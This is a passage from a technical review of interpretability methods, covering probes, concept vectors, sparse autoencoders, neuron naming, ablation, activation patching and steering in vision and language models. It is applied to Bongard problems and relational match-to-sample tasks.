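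Averaging isn't always best either. For colour–shape combinations in InternVL, it succeeded in 35.9% of trials, while probe directions restricted to the main axes of variation among the 36 combinations succeeded in 46.8%. For shapes in photographs, the averaged vectors succeeded in only 19.7% of trials in Qwen, 1.1% in InternVL and 25.8% in Gemma. The researchers suggest this is because isolated drawings of shapes are too different from shapes in photographs. The same problem could affect work on Bongard problems, where shape matters far more than colour.

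### Overlapping vectors and errors

Savietto and colleagues also tested whether overlap between concept vectors predicts mistakes. They asked the models whether a picture contained a target shape, such as a purple heart, among up to 40 others, and measured the highest cosine similarity between the target's vector and that of any other shape present. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose. With trials grouped by similarity, the correlation ranged from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent.

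These correlations are less impressive than they look, partly because grouping trials averages out most of the noise, which usually makes correlations stronger. The similarities also depend mainly on whether two objects share a colour or a shape, so anyone who expected a model to confuse purple hearts with purple stars would have predicted much the same errors without looking at the vectors. However, *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) provides some independent support, as it also traces errors of this kind in Qwen2.5-VL 7B to interference between partly overlapping representations.

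A second task gives better evidence because it compares concept vectors with another predictor, distance on a standard colour wheel. The models had to pick the colour most similar to a target. The researchers measured how far the chosen answer's score exceeded the average of the others, and compared this with how much more similar the chosen colour was to the target than the alternatives were. The correlation was 0.78–0.84 when they measured similarity between concept vectors, and 0.60–0.66 when they used distance on the colour wheel. Both measures predicted the models' choices about equally well, with 67–75% accuracy.

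The overlap between vectors thus contains information that the colour wheel lacks about how confident the models are. But equal steps on such a wheel don't look equally large to people, so a measure based on human colour perception would be a stronger baseline.

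## Finding features that nobody named in advance

Probes and concept vectors can only find a concept that someone has already thought of and collected examples for. A feature space may contain useful features that nobody would think to test for. To find them, researchers start from the network's own units, or from directions that an algorithm picks out, and then try to name what each one represents.

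### One unit at a time

Kharagorgiev's solver did the first half of this for Bongard problems. Its network learned from a million computer-drawn pictures, each showing one shape from 24 classes at a random position, size and rotation, and never trained on Bongard problems. For each problem, the solver searched the network's 1,050 yes-or-no features for a single one that perfectly separated ten pictures, five from each side, and also differed between the two held-back pictures, which were known to come from opposite sides. If no feature did both, the solver gave no answer. It answered 47 of 232 problems, which included Bongard's hundred and later ones by other designers, and 41 of those answers were correct.

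With this many features and so few pictures, some perfect splits will be luck. Suppose each feature is active in a share *p* of all pictures, regardless of the rule. The chance that it is on in all five left-hand pictures and off in all five right-hand ones is *p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁵, and the reverse pattern is equally likely. The expected number of lucky splits per problem is therefore

$$1050 \times 2p^5(1-p)^5.$$

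This is about two (1,050/512) for features that are on half the time, and 0.2 for features that are on in 20% of pictures. A lucky feature must then also differ between the two held-back pictures, which happens with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. If the features were independent, luck alone would produce an answer in about 64% of problems (149 of the 232) in the first case and 7% (16) in the second. The solver answered far fewer than 149, so its features are not both independent and on half the time. Many are probably on in very few pictures or nearly all of them, or duplicate one another.

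Whatever the features' activity rates, luck alone is very unlikely to explain 41 correct answers out of 47. A feature that differs between the two held-back pictures sorts either both correctly or both wrongly, so one that matched the groups only by luck is right half the time. If all 47 answers had been luck, 23 or 24 would have been correct on average, and the chance of 41 or more is about one in 11 million. The six errors suggest that about a dozen answers were luck, half of them right. In the other 35 or so problems, the feature presumably followed a real difference between the groups.

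A feature can sort the held-back pictures correctly without capturing the rule. Those pictures come from the same problem as the other ten, so if the designer used more ink on one side, a feature that responds to ink will sort them correctly too. Each feature also records only whether a pattern occurs anywhere in the picture, so a filter that responds to a circle gives the same value for one circle as for two. If such a feature separates one figure from two, it may be responding to the gap between figures, or to the smaller size that two figures need to fit in the frame.

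A separating feature is therefore only a candidate. To represent triangles, the feature that solved problem 6 would have to respond to all kinds of triangles in other pictures and stay off for stars, arrowheads and narrow quadrilaterals.

### Giving a unit a name

The usual way to name a unit is to run many pictures through the network, pick out those that activate the unit most strongly, and look for what they share. This is like solving a Bongard problem with the activating pictures in one group and all the others in the second, and it is just as easy to settle on the wrong rule.

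The best-known case is a neuron, or unit, in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google released in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Six years later, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that it detects a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it doesn't fire for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

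The Dobermann is especially useful because it has an animal's face but not the right shape, much like the nearly identical pictures that Bongard placed in opposite groups. The pool table has the right shape but no animal. Lists of top-activating pictures contain no examples like the Dobermann, which may be part of why the older interpretation lasted so long. A 30 October revision of Cammarata's essay adds that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

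If someone has outlined the objects in the pictures, an analyst can measure how well a name fits a unit. One common measure divides the area where the unit is active and the label applies by the area where either is true. If a unit is active in 40 cells of a picture, triangles cover 60 cells and 30 cells belong to both, the overlap is 30/70, or 0.43. The analyst can only score names that someone has already put on the pictures. If nobody labelled V shapes, a unit that detects them would get mediocre scores for "cat" and "car" and no score for "V".

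Generated pictures can reveal a pattern that activates a unit but is rare in the dataset. An algorithm starts from noise and changes the pixels in small steps that increase the unit's activation. A person still has to recognise the pattern, though, and the picture may not resemble anything familiar.

For language models, researchers now have other AI models write the descriptions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did this for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. To test the descriptions, they had a judge model, given only the description, predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it did so with 95% accuracy against random text. They also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with what the description predicted. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have undone. They then used the descriptions to write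 texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Random text is an easy contrast, however. Suppose a unit fires on 1% of pictures, and a description is right 95% of the time both when the unit fires and when it doesn't. In 10,000 pictures, the description matches 95 of the 100 that activate the unit, but also 495 that don't, so only 16% of its matches are correct. A description such as "pointed shapes" could score well against random pictures even if the unit responds only to triangles. Writing new examples is a stricter test, and it would be easy to do with line drawings, since a short program can draw as many pictures as needed that fit a description or just miss it.

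Naming neurons by their strongest activations also ignores the weak ones. In the same language model, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of the network, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%, so ignoring weak activations seems reasonable there. In a network that sorts pictures by distance, many small differences could add up, so the assumption that weak activations can be ignored would need a separate test.

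### More concepts than units

Some units may really respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, two units can hold three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, and a cut-off at zero removes the negative readings. If two concepts are present at strength 1, the reading along each of their directions is only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best when concepts rarely occur together. Most of the concepts affect both units, so neither unit has a simple name.

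This condition is doubtful for Bongard's drawings. A network for photographs may need to recognise thousands of things, such as cats and pool tables, but each photograph contains only a few of them. In a drawing, every figure has some size, position and orientation, so the concepts that matter most in Bongard problems are always present in some amount.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the standard version as

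$$a = \max\big(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here *x* is the vector from the original network and *a* is a list of activities, usually longer than *x*. Each column of *W*_dec is a learned direction, and its entry in *a* determines how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction x̂. The *b* terms are offsets. Training minimises

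$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so most entries of *a* end up at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active directions and a worse reconstruction. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps the *k* largest activities for each vector.

This objective does not measure meaning, and its penalty can work against the hope that the description with the least total activity will also be the one that makes sense to people. Suppose a large triangle's vector consists of 3 steps in a "large" direction and 4 steps in a "triangle" direction at right angles to it, and all learned directions have length 1. Using the two directions separately gives a penalty of (3 + 4)λ = 7λ. A single "large triangle" direction, (0.6, 0.8), reconstructs the vector just as well with an activity of 5, so the penalty is only 5λ. If the list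 has enough room, training may therefore produce separate features for large triangles, small triangles and large circles, but none for size. Such a list would be worse than the original space for a Bongard problem about size.

Even so, the method has found features that single units don't show. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied it to early layers of InceptionV1, where earlier research had found neurons that each respond to curves in a certain orientation. The sparse autoencoder found additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps between those orientations. It also split some neurons with several apparent meanings into parts that were easier to name.

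A combination of features can pick out concepts that a single feature can't. In the standard version, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several features are all active is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a combination can isolate a concept only if the smallest convex region around the concept's examples contains no other pictures. In the space with one unit for each of two figures' sizes, a straight line couldn't separate "same size" from "different size", but two features can isolate the same-size pictures if sizes vary in clear steps. Those pictures lie along the diagonal, and the two features enclose them from either side. The different-size pictures lie on both sides of the diagonal, so any convex region that contains them all also contains same-size pictures. An analyst who names features by what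 activates them might therefore find "same size" but not "different size".

### Concepts that form curves

A standard sparse autoencoder also represents each concept as a single direction, and a picture can have more or less of that concept. The orientation of a curve doesn't fit this scheme, because turning the curve through 360 degrees returns it to where it started, so its vectors should form a loop. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* lists many such shapes, including loops for the days of the week in language models and smooth surfaces for colour in image models, arranged by hue, saturation and lightness.

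A single direction describes a loop badly. For a circle centred on zero, a direction that can only take positive activity captures a quarter of the variance, because it helps on only half of the circle and accounts for only one of the two dimensions there. A sparse autoencoder can do better by using many directions, one for each small range of orientations, but its list of features then doesn't show that these directions belong together.

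Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single directions with blocks, each a small group of directions. The model's vector *x* becomes a sum of contributions from a few blocks, and the ideal objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-zD\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active blocks}),$$

where *D* contains the directions and *z* their activities. Once a block is active, using more of its directions costs nothing extra. Finding the exact optimum takes too much computation, so the researchers built three approximations, the simplest of which keeps the *k* blocks with the greatest overall activity. A block's overall activity indicates how strongly the concept is present, while the individual activities show which version of it is present. One block, for instance, covered both cabbages and cauliflowers. When the researchers generated pictures for points along a path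 through it, leafy heads changed smoothly into florets.

They first tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. Each data point was a sum of a few hidden features, some of them single directions and others circles, spheres or similar shapes. The blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of the hidden features, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder and 99% for an ideal solution. The researchers generated the data according to the method's assumption, so this result shows that the method works when that assumption is true. The scoring matched each hidden feature to the single block or direction that best predicted its presence. A sparse autoencoder that spreads a circle over ten directions is therefore scored on only one of them, even if the ten together describe the circle well.

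Nobody knows the hidden features of a real network, so the researchers compared how many bits it takes to describe vectors from the encoder DINOv3 using blocks of directions or separate directions. Listing which features are active usually takes the most bits. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000, each with three directions, takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 active directions out of 3,000 separate ones takes about 239. The total also includes the bits for the activities and the remaining error, so blocks that fit the data poorly need more bits there. Blocks still gave shorter descriptions overall, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest. Even when the researchers allowed 16 directions per block, the average block effectively used about three.

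For the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for every orientation. When Fel and colleagues rotated a synthetic curve through a full circle, the block's contribution traced a closed path. Components that repeat once, twice and three times per turn account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variation. The second component is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees, which could explain why some known curve neurons respond to both. On this account, the neurons and the directions found by Gorton are slices of one continuous feature, so the neurons' names are accurate but don't show what the neurons have in common.

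They also searched DINOv3 for lighting. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. Then they ranked the blocks by how closely each followed the lighting across all twelve. One block followed the amount of sunlight on the object and another the amount of cast shadow, whatever the object was. Because the renderer sets the lighting exactly, this is a much better check than looking at top-activating photographs. But they chose the concept in advance, so the search is closer to a probe than to the discovery of a feature nobody had thought of. Picking the best of many blocks also makes the match look somewhat better than it would on new objects.

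### The case for ordinary neurons

The need for any of these second networks is now disputed. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who co-wrote the work on blocks, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can mostly read its neurons directly. This matters for anyone studying a feature space, because the network computes with its neurons, while learned directions only approximate its vectors.

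As part of his argument, Cammarata retracts an example of superposition from *Zoom In*, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of unrelated dog neurons, for later neurons to put back together. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He also retrained the network with architectural changes meant to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

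His experiments with size are probably the best evidence, because the two explanations predict different results. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should have more mixed neurons. But across versions that differed 300-fold in size, he found that neurons in smaller networks stood for broader categories, such as one car neuron in place of several for different kinds of car. He thinks most meanings that look unrelated developed from a neuron's earlier meanings as it learned. In a language model, for example, a neuron for "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

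He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activity, counted separately. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but that was in GPT-2 XL, with other tools and criteria. The blogger thezvi rightly points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports a new estimate that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. This estimate is for the same model as the 2023 figure, but the criteria still differ.

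The criteria are the weakest part of the case. Cammarata himself writes that the share depends on how far one goes into weak activations and on what one counts as "one thing". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed. The map of Bongard pairs raised a similar difficulty, since an analyst who could reword the labels could connect almost any two problems. Zhang and colleagues go further by treating the question as relative to human vocabulary, so that a neuron has several meanings only if people have no single word for the set of inputs that activate it. The label "V shape" is supported by its fit with pictures that nobody used to come up with it, such as V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table.

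Other groups have reached similar results in language models with stricter measurements. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give a set of features as sparse as the one from sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John, which have little in common as inputs, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

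This measure covers less than the original complaint that a neuron fires for unrelated inputs at different times. It fits language models well because their output is words, so a contribution to that output can often be named. A network that only turns pictures into distances has no words in its output to supply those names.

Readable neurons aren't necessarily the best detectors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe is still the better tool for reading a known concept from a space.

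Some people at Anthropic also still hold the older view. Turner, Wu and Batson wrote in August, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context. Outside the company, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026), and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

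Hilton's figure and the 90% can both be roughly right, because describing a neuron takes much less than explaining what the network does with it. Nanda raises a related worry in Hindustan Times that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that nothing is missing. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it worries that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models become more capable. This change in priorities does not show that complete explanations are impossible, but the team was one of the groups that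 had tried hardest to find them.

### From photographs and text to Bongard problems

Of these studies, only Kharagorgiev's used Bongard problems. Gorton's study and the one by Fel and colleagues used networks for photographs, and most of the recent evidence about neurons comes from language models.

The results for neurons don't carry over directly to an embedding. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron as a unit inside a layer, after the nonlinear step. That step acts on each unit separately, so the choice of units matters. Rotating the final vector of a contrastive network, however, leaves the training loss unchanged, so its individual coordinates need not mean anything even if every neuron before them does. An analyst who wants readable units should therefore look inside the layers, as Kharagorgiev did, rather than at the coordinates that the nearest-centroid classifier compares.

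Sparse autoencoders and blocks work on either kind of vector, but they need a lot of data. The 12,000 Bongard-LOGO problems contain 144,000 support images. At 196 patches per image, this gives about 28 million patch vectors, although many would come from blank background. Directions already learned from photographs are available, but they may suit line drawings poorly. In the work on colour and shape vectors, directions from isolated drawings transferred badly to shapes in photographs, and transfer from photographs to drawings may be just as hard.

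The lighting experiment would be easy to adapt. A program could draw the same scene while changing only the number of figures from one to five, then only their size, and record which blocks or neurons respond to each change. It could also shrink the figures as their number grows, to keep the total ink constant. A block that encodes number should then pass through five positions in order, whatever the shapes are, while one that encodes ink should stay in place.

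## Testing whether the model uses what was found

A unit may track the number of figures, regardless of their shape or the amount of ink, without influencing the model's answers. To test for influence, researchers change something inside the model and check whether the answer changes. They can remove a value (ablation), copy one in from another run (activation patching) or add a vector of their choice (steering).

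### The interventions on a toy network

Consider a network that turns each picture into three numbers: the amount of ink, the number of figures, and a third unit that is zero for every picture. It computes

$$s = 2\times(\text{unit 2}) + 4\times(\text{unit 3}) - 3$$

and answers "two" if *s* is positive and "one" otherwise. A picture of one figure has the vector (4, 1, 0) and a score of −1. A picture of two figures has the vector (6, 2, 0) and a score of 1.

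Ablation usually sets a unit to zero. Zeroing the ink unit changes neither answer. Zeroing unit 2 gives both pictures a score of −3, so the network answers "one" to everything. It therefore depends on unit 2, though this doesn't show what unit 2 represents. Zero is an unnatural value here, since no picture contains zero figures. In a larger network, some of the damage may come from giving later layers inputs they never normally receive. Ablation can also miss a unit that the network uses. If a fourth unit held a copy of the count and the network took the larger of the two, removing either one alone would change nothing.

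Activation patching uses values from real pictures. Copying unit 2 from the two-figure picture into the run on the one-figure picture gives (4, 2, 0), and the answer switches to "two". Copying the ink unit instead gives (6, 1, 0), and the answer doesn't change. But patching shows only that unit 2 carries something that differs between the two runs and affects the answer. These pictures differ in both ink and number, so an analyst who didn't already know what unit 2 measures couldn't tell whether it carries ink or number. A better pair would be one large figure and two small ones with the same total ink, although the figures would differ in size.

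Steering adds a vector to the network's activations. The activations for the two pictures differ by (2, 1, 0), and adding this difference to the activations for the one-figure picture changes the network's answer to "two". Adding (0, 0, 1) also works, because it raises the score from −1 to 3. But no picture activates unit 3, so the network never uses it to count. Steering can therefore change the answer even along a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

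In real models, what a patch shows depends on how the two runs differ. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to the image vectors in one run to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. Anything in the picture could be responsible for the recovery. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the same picture in both runs, such as a blue strawberry, and changes only the prompt, which directs the model either to the picture or to general knowledge. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes swaps between image regions that contain squares of the same colour, so that only information about their order changes.

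The result also depends on which positions are patched. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports tests of nine models on pictures that conflict with their learned expectations. Replacing a layer's internal states at only the text positions changed 0–2% of the answers, while replacing them at all positions changed 60–84%. Patching only the text would have wrongly suggested that the layer was unimportant.

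### From matching objects to matching relations

Minegishi and colleagues combined similarity analysis with patching and ablation to study relational match-to-sample. Each of their images contains three objects. The colours and the sizes each follow one of five patterns, such as "all the same" or "middle one different", which gives 25 relations. The two samples share a relation but differ in shape and in their particular colours and sizes. The relational candidate has the same relation as the samples, and the object candidate reuses their objects.

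The model has to answer A or B. It gets each of the 729 trials with the candidates in both orders, so a model that always answers A picks the relational candidate 50% of the time.

For each layer, the researchers correlated the six cosine similarities between the four images' vectors with two target tables:

| Pair | Relational target | Object target |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 and sample 2 | 0 | 0 |
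| Sample 1 and relational candidate | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 2 and relational candidate | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 1 and object candidate | 0 | 1 |
| Sample 2 and object candidate | 0 | 1 |
| The two candidates | 0 | 0 |

The two targets have a correlation of −0.5, so when one score rises, the other tends to fall. In any trial, the relational score is higher exactly when the samples are, on average, more similar to the relational candidate than to the object candidate. The first row is 0 in both columns because the researchers didn't want to reward general likeness between the samples. Changing that row to 1 in the relational target made little difference in any of the 14 open models they tested.

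In Qwen3.5-4B, the object score was higher in the early layers, and the relational score overtook it at about 0.45 of the network's depth. In the 9B model, this happened at about 0.30. The 4B model chose the relational candidate in 77.3% of trials, and the 9B model did so in 89.3%. In the 0.8B model, the object score stayed at about 0.6 to 0.8 and the relational score near −0.6 in every layer.

Minegishi and colleagues consider this consistent with the small model's relational rate of 50.0%. But a model that answered according to this arrangement would nearly always choose the object candidate, so its relational rate would be close to zero. A model that always gives the same letter would get 50%, and they mention that some of the open models strongly favour A. Shared objects seem to organise the small model's space but not determine its answers.

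In InternVL3-14B, too, arrangement and answers did not change together. Its relational rate rose from 10% with two objects per image to 83% with twenty, but the largest gap between its relational and object scores correlated only weakly with the number of objects (0.15). In the other five models tested this way, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.81.

The late layers might also group the images by a simpler cue than the relation. The samples and the relational candidate each contain only one kind of shape, while the object candidate mixes shapes. When the researchers rebuilt the object candidate with one kind of shape, the relational rates of six models changed by at most 1.9 points, so the answers don't depend on this cue. But they report no similarity analysis for the rebuilt images, so the cue may still contribute to the grouping in the late layers.

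### A few heads, and a way around them

For the patching, Minegishi and colleagues used Gemma-4-26B, which chose the relational candidate in 99.7% of trials. The relational candidate was image A in the first run and image B in the second. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the second run into the first, at the position where the model is about to produce the letter. They then measured how much this changed the difference between the model's logits (raw scores) for A and B, calculated as A minus B.

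Most heads had hardly any effect. Copying head 12 in layer 28 of 30 lowered the difference by 1.02, which would reduce a 95% probability of A to about 87%. Head 11 in layer 12 had the clearest effect towards A, so the researchers regard it as supporting the object match. In five further models, with 30 trials each, the strongest relational head was always in the second half of the network, and its effect ranged from −0.32 to −1.36.

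The researchers then zeroed heads in Gemma-4-26B and repeated 30 difficult trials in both orders. Zeroing the strongest relational head lowered the relational rate for direct answers from 100% to 86.7%, and zeroing the strongest three lowered it to 50%. The rate returned to 100% when they asked the model, with those heads still zeroed, to reason step by step before answering.

The three heads are therefore necessary for direct answers but not for solving the problem. The model can evidently extract the pattern in some other way and put it into words, which it can then use like any other text. Nobody has traced how it does this. If the researchers had tested only direct answers, they might have claimed that they had found the model's representation of the relation and that removing it removes the ability. Anyone making such a claim needs to specify how the model was answering and at which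 layers and positions they intervened.

Testing these heads only with step-by-step reasoning could have led the researchers to the opposite mistake. The ablation would have changed nothing, so they could have dismissed heads that the model relies on whenever it answers directly.

### Relation or letter?

The patching result alone can't show whether head 12 represents the relation or only passes the correct letter to the output. The two runs in the experiment differ in which letter is correct, so copying a head that only passes on the letter would have a large effect, even if other parts of the model had already computed the relation. Head 12 is also close to the output, where one would expect to find a head of that kind.

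When the model reasons step by step, it still has to end with A or B, and it does so correctly without the three heads, so they aren't a general mechanism for producing letters. But after writing out its reasoning, the model can copy the letter from its own text. When there is no such text, the heads could still carry the choice from the images to the output.

The fall to 50% slightly favours the messenger explanation. According to Minegishi and colleagues, relational heads compete with object heads. If so, removing the relational heads should let the object heads dominate and push the relational rate well below 50%. A rate of exactly 50% looks more like a model that answers at random or always gives the same letter, although the remaining heads might also happen to balance. Counting how often the damaged model answered A would help settle this.

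The best evidence that the relational heads do more than carry an answer letter comes from ARC, where the answer is a grid of colours and there are no candidates to choose from. Heads that only carried a letter should not matter on these tasks. Gemma-4-26B was given 66 of them as images, and the larger Gemma-4-31B was given 80. In both models, zeroing the top three relational heads reduced the share of correct cells more than zeroing three random heads.

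However, they drew the random heads only three times per model, and from all layers. Two of the three relational heads in the 26B model are in layer 28, and heads so close to the output may matter for almost any answer. The researchers counted cells because exact matching was uninformative. The intact 26B model solved about 23% of the tasks, but scores fell to near zero in the comparison, so removing any three heads may do considerable general damage. The prompt left out the instruction to think step by step but still asked for the grid "after your reasoning", which makes it a little surprising that these heads mattered at all.

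The effects of random heads can vary widely. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, forced sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to one part of a picture. They measured how much more probable the correct answer became when that part contained the answer than when it contained a wrong option. For random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, the difference ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of their 12 chosen sets did significantly better than its random counterparts. When they stopped heads from attending to the image, two of the chosen sets had effects 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. These interventions differ from zeroing three heads, but three random draws look like too few for the ARC comparison, and the random heads should come from the same layers as the relational heads.

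A better patching contrast would keep the letter the same and change the relation. Suppose A is correct in both runs, but the sizes follow small, large, small in one and small, small, large in the other. Copying a head's output from one run to the other would change nothing if the head carries only the letter, but should weaken the preference for A if it carries the pattern.

### Same and different

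Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) had already used this kind of control in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. They trained image encoders to judge whether two objects were the same in both shape and colour, using 16 shapes and 16 colours. In a harder task, the encoder saw two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the pairs had the same relation, either both "same" or both "different".

In CLIP's encoder, each object's patches attended mostly to one another in the first half of the network and then to the other object. The researchers call these the perceptual and relational stages. Their order resembles the later finding that vision-language models group images first by objects and then by relation.

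To test the perceptual stage, they looked for directions that carried only colour. They trained a rotation of the space and a mask that selects which rotated coordinates to copy from one picture to another. Suppose a picture shows an orange cross and a brown cross, so the answer is "different". Copying brown into the orange cross should change the answer to "same". The brown comes from a picture whose answer is also "different", so copying the answer instead of the colour would leave it unchanged.

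These swaps succeeded for both colour and shape in the early layers, but did no better than chance from layer 5 on. A trained rotation might change the answer through a route the network never uses, like unit 3 in the toy network. As a check, the researchers copied from the wrong object in the source picture, and this did no better than chance. The harder task is less well controlled, because copying the overall answer would succeed about half the time.

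They also tested how abstract the comparison is by giving both objects the same made-up colour or shape vector. The encoder often classified the objects as "same" when the vector was the sum of two real ones, and somewhat less often when it was their average. It rarely did so when each coordinate was drawn separately from its usual range, and never did when the vector was random. So the comparison works without memorised objects, but only for vectors that resemble those of real objects.

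For the relational stage, Lepori and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each pair in the harder task as "same" or "different". The probes became almost perfect around layer 5 and stayed that way. Adding the probe's "different" direction to a "same" pair at layer 5 reliably changed the encoder's final answer, but the effect dropped sharply when the direction was added in later layers. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that was already "same" had little effect, so the answers did not change simply because the representation was disturbed.

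The probe can thus still read the judgement at the objects' positions long after changing it there has stopped affecting the output. The encoder has probably passed it on to other positions by then, and attention from the objects to the background does rise sharply after layer 6. It is also possible that the later layers use a different direction from the one the probe found.

DINOv2 gave similar results, but steering was much less effective in three other encoders, which still solved 87.7–93.4% of the harder problems. A single direction for "same" is therefore only one way to solve the task. Models with similar attention patterns can also differ in ability. On realistic pictures of 3D objects, DINOv2 showed the same two stages as CLIP, but its accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 93.9% for CLIP.

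Lepori and colleagues also tried building the two stages into an untrained encoder. On the harder task, ordinary training left its accuracy at chance. Rewarding separate representations of shape and colour raised accuracy to 54.4%, and rewarding the sequence of attention left it at 50.1%. Rewarding both raised it to 94.1%. This is good evidence that the two stages help, though it doesn't show that every successful encoder needs them.

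### Vectors for "above" and "below"

A function vector is a steering vector meant to represent a whole task. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) looked for such vectors in two vision-language models, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. They gave each model four pictures with worked examples. For instance, each example might name an object and the object above it. The model then had to name the object above a given object in a new picture, without being told the relation.

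To find the heads involved, they averaged each head's output over many prompts with the same relation. They inserted this average into prompts whose four examples mixed up the relations, and measured how much the probability of the correct object rose. They summed the average outputs of the ten heads that raised it most to get the function vector, then added this vector to a middle layer while the model answered a question with no examples.

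On pictures of previously unused objects, Qwen3-VL reached 23.3% accuracy with the vector and 21.3% with four worked examples. Each picture contains six objects, so picking one of the other five at random would be right 20% of the time. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the vector encodes the relation.

After the researchers adjusted the vector on 1,000 training examples, without changing the model, accuracy rose to 72.2%. The model can evidently find the object above another one with the right prompting, much as Phi could solve Bongard problems once its prompt included trained additions. But the training may have created an input that the model never produces on its own, so the result is better evidence of what the model can do than of what it does with the worked examples.

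The vectors for OpenFlamingo are even harder to interpret. Those for "above", "below", "left" and "right" have cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.96 with one another, so most of what they contain can't be specific to a relation. The shared part might be an instruction like "answer with the name of an object in the picture". Fu and colleagues found that OpenFlamingo's vectors from artificial pictures also work on photographs, which they take as a sign of general spatial knowledge, but a general instruction to name an object would transfer just as well. In Qwen3-VL, the similarities range from −0.02 to 0.56, so much more of each vector could be specific to its relation.

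Combining vectors is a stronger test. For a new relation such as "above left", the researchers took one solved example and weighted each basic vector by the probability it gave to the correct object. If "above" and "left" each gave it 0.4 and the other two each gave it 0.1, those probabilities became the weights. The mixture raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy to 45.1%, from 28.7% with four worked examples. If the four vectors were interchangeable, the mixture would be nearly the same for every new relation and would be unlikely to help the model pick the right object.

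### Concrete and abstract concepts

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) used steering to compare objects, visual styles, emotions and abstract concepts such as justice. For each concept, they averaged the vectors of 100 pictures with the concept and subtracted the average for 100 pictures without it. They added the difference at one layer while the model described another picture, and GPT-4o judged whether the description now contained the concept.

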